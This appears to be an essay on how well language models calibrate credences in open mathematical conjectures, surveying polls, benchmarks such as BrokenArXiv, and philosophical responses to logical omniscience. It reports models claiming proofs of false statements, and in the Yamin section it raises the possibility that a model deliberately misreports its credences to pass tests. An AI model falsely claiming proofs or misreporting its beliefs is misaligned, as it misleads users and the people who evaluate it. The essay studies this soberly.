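A model can also doubt its abilities too much. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an employee who isn't a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The employee told it to try again and sent encouragement such as "believe in yourself". Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

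According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because it had learned in training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. The encouragement seems to have helped it overcome its scepticism. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the result, and Claude helped produce a version in Lean.

This tells us very little about calibration, because Anthropic published no numerical probability from Claude. Claude was also right to doubt that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, since it didn't prove it. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis is no closer to a solution than before. The new bound was an unrequested by-product.

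More importantly, we heard about this attempt because it succeeded. Suppose a model gives itself a 5% chance on each of 100 hard problems and solves five of them. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but a company could still truthfully report five cases in which the model succeeded after giving itself a low chance. To judge the estimates, we would need to know about the other 95 attempts.

The new bound should also barely change anyone's credence in the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that no more than about a third of the zeros are off the line, but few people who doubted the hypothesis expected it to fail that badly. Even a proof that the proportion on the line is 100% in the limit would allow exceptions.

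### Expert opinion on P versus NP

Gasarch polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) concludes that confidence in P≠NP has been increasing, since the share of respondents who chose it rose from 61% to 83% to 88%.

| Poll | Respondents | P≠NP | P=NP | Share for P≠NP among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
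| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The last column shows almost no change. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form, and everyone chose a side. He thinks the field has matured but grants that the form may have discouraged other answers. So most of the apparent increase may come from how he asked the question.

The share of people who choose an answer also does not measure their credence in it. If all 124 respondents had given P≠NP a probability of 70%, all of them would have chosen it. The poll's 88% is therefore compatible with almost any average credence above 50%, and a model would be mistaken to use that figure as its probability for P≠NP.

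Forecasts of when someone will settle the problem are less stable. The share of respondents who expected a solution by 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019, although Gasarch saw little or no progress between the last two polls. The blog post *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports that New Scientist once put the probability of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. No solution came, but one miss at 50% is almost no evidence for or against the method.

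One respondent, Lance Fortnow, joked that a solution is always 50 years away. If the chance of a solution is the same every year and the average wait is 50 years, there is an 18% chance of a solution in the next ten years. If the problem is still open after ten years, the chance for the following ten is again 18%. Under this assumption, a model's forecasts for a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches, unless there is progress. Among forecasts made at the same time, the probability should never be higher for an earlier deadline than for a later one.

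### Models' credences in open conjectures

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of the probabilities that language models assign to open conjectures being true. There are only informal polls. In *P=NP?*, the software company Opper asked three models to choose between yes, no and "I don't know". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "I don't know" because there is no proof, and the third model chose no. In another Opper poll, all six models bet that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

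These votes have the same weakness as Gasarch's polls. A model might assign 95% probability to P≠NP and still choose "I don't know" if it takes the question to be about what mathematicians have proved.

The votes may also just repeat expert opinion, as the sceptic about amortized inference would expect. In a further vote on P versus NP, Opper quotes Grok 4.1 Fast citing Gasarch's polls as one reason for voting no. Using expert opinion as evidence is reasonable, and a sensible non-mathematician would do the same.

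### Judging credences without a proof

We can detect some bad credences while a conjecture is still open. The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the ordinary one to a family of functions that includes the zeta function. It therefore implies the ordinary hypothesis and can't be more likely to be true. Suppose a model gives the ordinary hypothesis 92% and the generalised one 95%, and each hypothesis has a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. At the model's odds, a bettor can buy the ordinary ticket for 92 cents and sell the generalised one for 95 cents. If the generalised hypothesis is true, the two payouts cancel, and if it is false, the bettor owes nothing. The bettor therefore keeps at least 3 cents.

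It is easy to get implications between conjectures backwards. The complexity class NL contains the problems that a certain kind of machine can solve with very little memory. All of these problems are in P, and everything in P is in NP, so NL=NP would imply P=NP. P≠NP therefore can't be more likely than NL≠NP, but one expert is quoted in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch as saying that it is. This is probably a slip, since Gasarch puts the two in the right order in his note beside the comment, but a tester might well find similar slips in models.

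In a subtler case from Khaitan and colleagues, the model gave itself an 80% chance of settling a problem about magnetic fields on large domains and a 70% chance of settling a related one about magnetic Cheeger constants. The second result later turned out to follow from the first. The forecasts can still be consistent, because the 80% includes the chance of refuting the first claim, which would have left the second open. The model may also not have known about the link at the time. A fair test should use only implications that the model already knows or could find with a little work.

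A reasoner should give equivalent statements the same credence, unless it can't be expected to know that they are equivalent. Every pair of twin primes after 3 and 5 has the form 6n − 1 and 6n + 1, so the twin prime conjecture is equivalent to the claim that these two numbers are both prime for infinitely many n. A model can check this in a few lines, so it should give both claims the same probability. In 1984 Guy Robin proved a less obvious equivalence, that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when an inequality about sums of divisors holds for every number above 5,040. A reasoner who had never seen his theorem could be excused for giving the inequality a different credence from the hypothesis, but a model that can state the theorem should give them the same one.

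### Responding to numerical evidence

A tester can also see how a model's credence responds to computations. Suppose a conjecture about all whole numbers starts with a credence of 50% and, if it is false, its smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 12.

| Numbers checked without a counterexample | Chance of passing if the conjecture is false | Credence afterwards |
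|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| All numbers of up to 3 digits | 75% | 57% |
| All numbers of up to 6 digits | 50% | 67% |
| All numbers of up to 9 digits | 25% | 80% |

The particular numbers depend on an invented assumption, but the credence should generally rise slowly with the size of the range. A model that treated a million successful cases as near proof would often be wrong. Adamczewski's results include counterexamples to three conjectures by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, at 51,156, 69,383 and 550,172. A tester could describe an unfamiliar conjecture to a model in two separate conversations, saying in one that it holds up to a thousand and in the other that it holds up to a billion, and compare the answers.

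A failed search for a counterexample should also slightly raise a model's credence in the conjecture. If a model gives a conjecture 90% and would have a 30% chance of finding a counterexample if it were false, its credence after a failed search should be 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70), or about 93%. Jenne and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Proofs made up 40% of the claimed solutions on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 65% on the third, by which time most of the easy counterexamples had presumably been found. But the researchers used a different model for each attempt, and the third produced only 17 claimed solutions.

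### Conjectures settled after training

A model's credences can be coherent and change sensibly with evidence but still be wrong, so we also need to test them on conjectures with known answers. The best candidates are conjectures settled after the model's training data ended.

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) describes how language models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July and disproved the Jacobian conjecture later that month. Most mathematicians had believed the unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A model that repeated their confidence and gave the conjecture a 90% probability of being true would get a Brier score of 0.81 on that question. But a calibrated forecaster would also sometimes be wrong at 90%, so three famous conjectures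 are too few to show whether a model is calibrated. Surprising refutations also attract more attention, so famous cases are a biased sample.

The conjectures in Adamczewski's study would make a better test, because most of them are obscure and Lean has checked the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Of the 23 that cost the most to settle, 17 were true and 6 were false. A tester could ask an older model for its credence in each statement before showing it any proof, since newer models may have seen the published proofs in training.

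Such a test would cover only the conjectures that models can settle with little compute. These may be true more or less often than those that remain open, so good calibration on them wouldn't guarantee good calibration on the rest.

The tester must also specify whether the credence is in the conjecture as written or as intended. Some of the counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' sample were as simple as a graph with a single vertex, which whoever posed the conjecture had surely meant to exclude. A model might sensibly give a conjecture 20% as written and 90% as intended. Nearly 60 counterexamples passed a check by another copy of the model that found them. If they are all correct, nearly 30% of the 200 conjectures are false as written, so an average credence of 90% in these statements would be much too high.

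Stating a conjecture in Lean removes the ambiguity, but the Lean version may not match what its author meant. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the 492 Lean versions probably don't.

### Claimed proofs of false statements

Claiming to have proved a statement implies near certainty that it is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests such claims by models with a benchmark called BrokenArXiv. The researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers and changed them so that they were false if the papers were right. For example, they reversed an implication or restated a conjecture that the paper had disproved. They asked models to prove the altered statements. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it couldn't prove it.

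The table also shows how often each model correctly answered a separate set of research-level questions. In the last column, I calculate how much a model's claimed proof should persuade someone who initially gave the statement a 50% chance of being true and hasn't read the proof. I assume that the model would claim to prove every true statement, so the figures are upper limits.

| Model | Claimed to prove a false statement | Right answers on research questions | Highest credence after a claimed proof |
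|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85.8% | 59.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 54% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 90.8% | 45.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% | 51% |

A claimed proof from most of these models therefore provided almost no evidence until someone checked it. Mathematicians who worked with models in late 2025 had similar experiences. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) cites a collaboration in which about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong, and a separate report of models claiming false counterexamples. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 on BrokenArXiv, so newer models may do better still.

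These results don't show that the models believed the false statements. A request to prove something suggests that it is true, and a model may write a proof because the user asked for one. High credence in some of the statements might even have been reasonable. If a paper has just refuted a conjecture that most experts believed, a model that hasn't seen the paper could reasonably assign the conjecture a probability of 80%, but it would still be wrong to claim a proof.

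To separate belief from compliance, a tester could ask a model for its credence in each statement in one conversation and for a proof in another. The proof prompt should let the model refute the statement or leave it unresolved, as Jenne and colleagues' prompts did. A model that gave a statement 30% and then claimed to prove it without finding any new argument would be too ready to comply. If it gave the statement 95%, and gave equally high credences to many other false statements, its credences would also be at fault.

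## Whether language models solve the problem of logical omniscience

Standard probability theory has only one instruction for a reasoner facing an unproved theorem, which is to be certain of it. A solution to the problem of logical omniscience would replace this with a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It would have to:

- allow credences strictly between 0 and 1 in claims that logic has already settled
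- respect the logical relations that the reasoner has noticed
- let the credences improve as the reasoner computes more
- explain why these credences are the rational ones.

Graded credences alone are easy to get, since anyone can assign 50% to every question. Philosophers have been trying to combine them with the other requirements for more than seventy years.

### Weaker rules for coherence

I. J. Good called a probability dynamic if thinking alone could change it. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether a position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play, but a program can examine only a limited number of moves, and its estimate changes as it looks further ahead. Good also held that a rational agent should consider the time and effort that thinking takes when deciding how long to think. This explains why someone would guess a distant digit of pi instead of calculating it, but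 not why they should assign a probability of 10% rather than 60% to a particular value, such as 7.

In 1967, Hacking proposed changing the axioms so that a claim is possible for a person unless they know it to be false, and their credences have to be coherent only across those possibilities. Pettigrew uses this idea to answer a newer argument for omniscience, which is based on accuracy instead of bets. Suppose a far digit of pi is 3. A credence of 0.10 in "the digit is 7" has a squared error of 0.01, while a credence of 0 has none. The digit is 3 in every logically possible world, so 0 is more accurate in all of them. But the reasoner hasn't ruled out that the digit is 7, and in that case a credence of 0 would have a squared error of 1, so 0 is not more accurate in every possibility still open to the reasoner.

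The obvious worry is that someone who never notices anything can never be at fault. Excusing only failures to make difficult inferences might address this worry, but it would bring back the requirement of omniscience, as Sinan Dogramaci explains in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. Logicians have complete proof systems in which every step is simple, so a reasoner who must take every simple step must believe every logical truth. Any workable excuse therefore has to depend on how many steps the reasoner has time for, not on how hard each one is.

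Daniel Garber weakened the axioms differently in 1983, to solve a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies the extra shift, which counted strongly in the theory's favour. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew about the shift would have learned nothing from this, because it would already have known everything the theory implied. Garber treated "the theory implies the shift" as a basic sentence with its own credence. Suppose a physicist has 30% credence in the theory, and thinks this implication has a 50% chance of holding if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. When she discovers that the implication holds, she should raise her credence in the theory to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.14), or about 52%.

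Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every truth-functional tautology, so the first-year student who is unsure about (((p → q) → p) → p) before finishing her truth table would again count as irrational.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner assign credences only to a restricted stock of sentences, and that those credences respect only the relations that limited deduction can establish. Adding sentences or allowing more deduction adds constraints. This suits a mathematician who is thinking about a few dozen related statements, but many sets of credences will satisfy the constraints, and she may have no reason to choose one over another.

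### Impossible worlds and limited depth

Hintikka's semantics treats people as logically omniscient because theorems are true in every possible world. He later supported adding impossible worlds, in which some theorems are false. A person unsure about a digit of pi could then consider ten worlds, one for each possible value, although arithmetic rules out nine of them. The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty*, on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that such worlds are hard to imagine. We can picture a coin landing tails when it landed heads, but not mathematics turning out differently.

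Deciding which impossible worlds to allow is also hard. If we allow all of them, "A and B" can be true in a world where A is false, and the reasoner's credences need not respect even obvious logical relations. If we instead require each world to contain every simple consequence of what is true in it, then by Dogramaci's point about simple steps, any world that breaks the laws of logic would contain an outright contradiction. Excluding those worlds would leave only the possible ones.

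Some philosophers explain particular cases of ignorance without changing the worlds. Kubyshkina and Petrolo count a person as ignorant about a claim if they don't grasp its topic, which covers the case of William III and nuclear war. In 2026 Wolfgang Schwarz discussed people who know how warm it is but don't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" picks out. Neither explanation accounts for the student's ignorance, because she grasps p and q and understands the symbols but hasn't done the work.

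Depth-bounded logics are an attempt to measure that work. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of knowledge about knowledge an agent can handle. Its example is a puzzle in which several children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. The children are told that at least one of them is muddy, and each must use the others' answers to work out whether they are muddy too. With k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve the puzzle. But a formula that doesn't refer to anyone's knowledge has depth zero, and in this logic every agent knows all the theorems of depth zero, including the student's formula.

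Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi proposed a measure in 2009 that does apply to the student. They count the nested suppositions an argument needs, and her formula needs one. If p is true, the formula is true because it ends in p. If p is false, then p → q is true, which makes (p → q) → p false and the whole formula true. The measure therefore allows a reasoner limited to depth zero to be unsure of the formula, but not a reasoner at depth one. For any fixed depth, a computer can check such inferences in polynomial time. But the measure doesn't account for the length of a calculation. Following a program line by line on a known input takes no suppositions, so even at depth zero a reasoner with a full description of the run must know what it prints after a billion steps.

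Logical inductors come closer to meeting all four requirements, mostly because their definition limits computation itself. Their credences also have a justification, which is that no efficient trader can exploit them. However, *Logical Induction* guarantees little about their credences on any particular day.

| Proposal | Graded credences in theorems | Respects noticed relations | Improves with computation | Justifies its credences |
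|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Left open | Yes | Only the decision to stop thinking |
| Hacking and Pettigrew | Yes | Yes | As the reasoner rules out possibilities | Partly, since nothing is surely better by the reasoner's own lights |
| Garber | Except for tautologies | Yes | As the reasoner discovers implications | No |
| Gaifman | Yes | Within the stock of sentences | As the stock and the deductions grow | Partly |
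| Impossible worlds | Yes | Depends on the worlds allowed | As the reasoner excludes worlds | No |
| Depth-bounded logic (D'Agostino and Floridi) | Above the depth limit | Up to the limit | As the limit rises | No |
| Logical inductors | Yes | In the limit | In the limit, at no known rate | No efficient trader can exploit them |

### The case that models are a practical answer

Christiano and colleagues come close to this position when they accept that a trained network might become a good heuristic estimator, as do Bengio and colleagues with Scientist AI. Neither paper claims that existing language models solve the problem, but there is a reasonable case that they do.

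The known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to use, while a language model gives a numerical estimate within seconds. The model also accepts questions that nobody has translated into a formal language, such as whether a proof strategy looks promising. It can improve its answer by reasoning for longer, as Meta's Code World Model did when predicting program outputs.

Chess offers a precedent for accepting such a device without a theory. The program AlphaZero used a trained network to estimate the expected result from a position, then refined the estimate by searching ahead. Nobody can derive the rational credence for a complicated position from first principles, but AlphaZero's estimates were good enough to win games.

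This precedent is limited because AlphaZero's network learned from games the program played against itself, so its estimates predict results between imperfect players. It may favor one side in a position that would be drawn with perfect play. Language models similarly learn what writers tend to assert, which can differ from what is true. Chess programmers can check some estimates exactly, because computers have solved the positions with seven or fewer pieces. Mathematical estimates can likewise be checked against the large set of claims that a computer can settle.

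### The case that they only imitate one

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a general version of this charge in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine words according to patterns in text without reference to meaning. We can extend the charge to credences in theorems, although their paper wasn't about those.

The objection that language models come with no guarantee seems weak. Mathematicians don't come with one either, and a logical inductor can satisfy its guarantee while assigning absurd probabilities for longer than anyone could wait.

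Dependence on wording is more damaging. Adding an irrelevant remark about a phone battery changed how badly GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts contradicted one another. A reasoner's credences ought to respect the logical relations it can recognize. If a model would agree, when asked, that two questions are equivalent, ignorance of that equivalence doesn't excuse giving them different probabilities. The fault is a matter of degree, however, and the contradictions in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were small in Potash's tests.

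A language model might simply borrow its credences from experts. It is reasonable to give weight to expert opinion on P versus NP, but someone who could only borrow opinions would have no basis for judging a new claim, and an hour of calculation would not improve their answers. If models were like this, they would have graded credences but no way of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

### Whether a model has credences at all

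Both cases depend on a model's stated number reflecting something about the model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the number is just text, unconnected to anything else the model does. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that a belief be measured by how far a person is prepared to act on it, which suggests a way to find out. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) likewise included use among their criteria for attributing beliefs to language models.

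Yamin and colleagues tested this with medical diagnosis. In one conversation, they gave a model the facts about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

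If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient, its decision should add no information. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 150. The disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the first group and 25% of the second have it, the decisions contained information that the stated probability did not include.

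All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. A 5% reduction would lower an error of 0.200 to 0.190, so the discrepancies for the strongest models can fairly be called small on average. But they were larger for heart disease, where the reduction was 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

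Noise could explain part of this. If a model's stated numbers vary randomly around a stable credence, its decision in another conversation provides a second measurement of that credence, and two measurements predict better than one. So a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has information that its stated numbers leave out.

As the model's stated probability of disease rises, its choices should also shift towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill. They clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes did not change as the probability rose. Only for Llama on fever did the choices contradict the expected pattern.

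Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's overall probability of disease matched the average of its probabilities given some further fact about the patient. The models typically missed by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and doing well on the decision tests didn't reliably mean doing well on this one. People, too, can sincerely hold contradictory credences and act on them.

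No test of this kind can prove that a model has credences. Yamin and colleagues show that passing both decision tests means only that a roughly rational agent with the stated credences could have behaved the same way. A model that deliberately misreported its credences might also pass. Still, at least for the stronger models, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the stated credences are text unconnected to the models' decisions.

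The patients' conditions were facts about the world, but the same design would work for mathematics. A tester could ask the model in one conversation for the probability that a number is prime, and in another ask it to answer "prime", "composite" or "pass". Among numbers that the model had given a 5% probability of being prime, those it called prime should be prime no more often than the rest.

### An instrument without a theory

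A language model could give excellent credences even if we couldn't explain what makes them right. We can justify a credence that a random 30-digit number is prime by how often such numbers are prime, but we could justify the model's credence in the Riemann hypothesis only by its having done well on other claims.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's 1995 notion of bounded optimality might supply part of the missing justification. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better in its environment. By this standard, a network that can run only a few quick divisibility checks is right to give any number that passes them a probability of being prime equal to the frequency of primes among such numbers, since no network with the same limits would have a lower expected log loss.

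This justifies only the best possible network, which training may not find, as with four-digit multiplication. The standard also depends on the mix of questions. A network that is optimal on average could still be badly wrong about a rare kind of claim, because improving on those claims would make it less accurate on common ones.

Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements may always be partly subjective. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combines probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on such statements. MacFie relates this to the "semi-rigorous proofs" of the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who imagined future papers that would give a theorem's probability and the cost of making it certain. MacFie thinks such probabilities would be inherently subjective. If he is right, two reasoners with equal computing time could disagree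 about a conjecture without either being irrational, and even a complete theory of logical uncertainty would not determine a single probability for a language model to match.

A language model can be a good engineering solution without being a theory of rational credence. Logical induction is such a theory, but it isn't usable in practice. Models don't explain their credences, but they can still be used without an explanation. A stronger reason against using them would be that their opinions are merely borrowed, because in that case their credences would fail on new claims.

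### Claims on which nobody has an opinion

To test that prediction, we need sentences that no one has discussed and whose sensible credences differ in ways that can't be inferred from the wording. One example is the claim that, for a random odd 12-digit number c, at least one of the nine numbers n² + n + c, with n from 1 to 9, is prime. All nine are odd, because n² + n is always even. How many are divisible by 3 depends on the remainder when c is divided by 3.

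| Remainder of c | Values divisible by 3 | Approximate credence that at least one value is prime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 64% |

The numbers c, c + 2 and c + 4 always have three different remainders when divided by 3. A tester can therefore produce three claims that look almost identical but deserve quite different credences. No human has a view on any of them. A model with only a general impression of such claims should give all three about the same probability, while one that has learned to estimate should separate them, which requires adding up twelve digits. The tester would have to limit the model's reasoning, since a model with enough time could check the nine numbers.

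A model that passed would still have learned its method from human writing, because textbooks explain how small divisors affect the frequency of primes. But learning a method is different from copying a conclusion, and we don't say that mathematicians only imitate reasoning because they learned their methods from other people.

Famous conjectures need another approach, because a model's training text always includes opinions about them. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, but change every expert's opinion of a conjecture from belief to doubt in one copy. The difference between the two models' credences would show how much they depend on the stated opinions. Any remaining agreement would be harder to interpret, because it could come from numerical evidence and heuristic arguments in the text, or from traces of expert opinion that the rewriting missed, such as the many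 papers that assume the conjecture is true.
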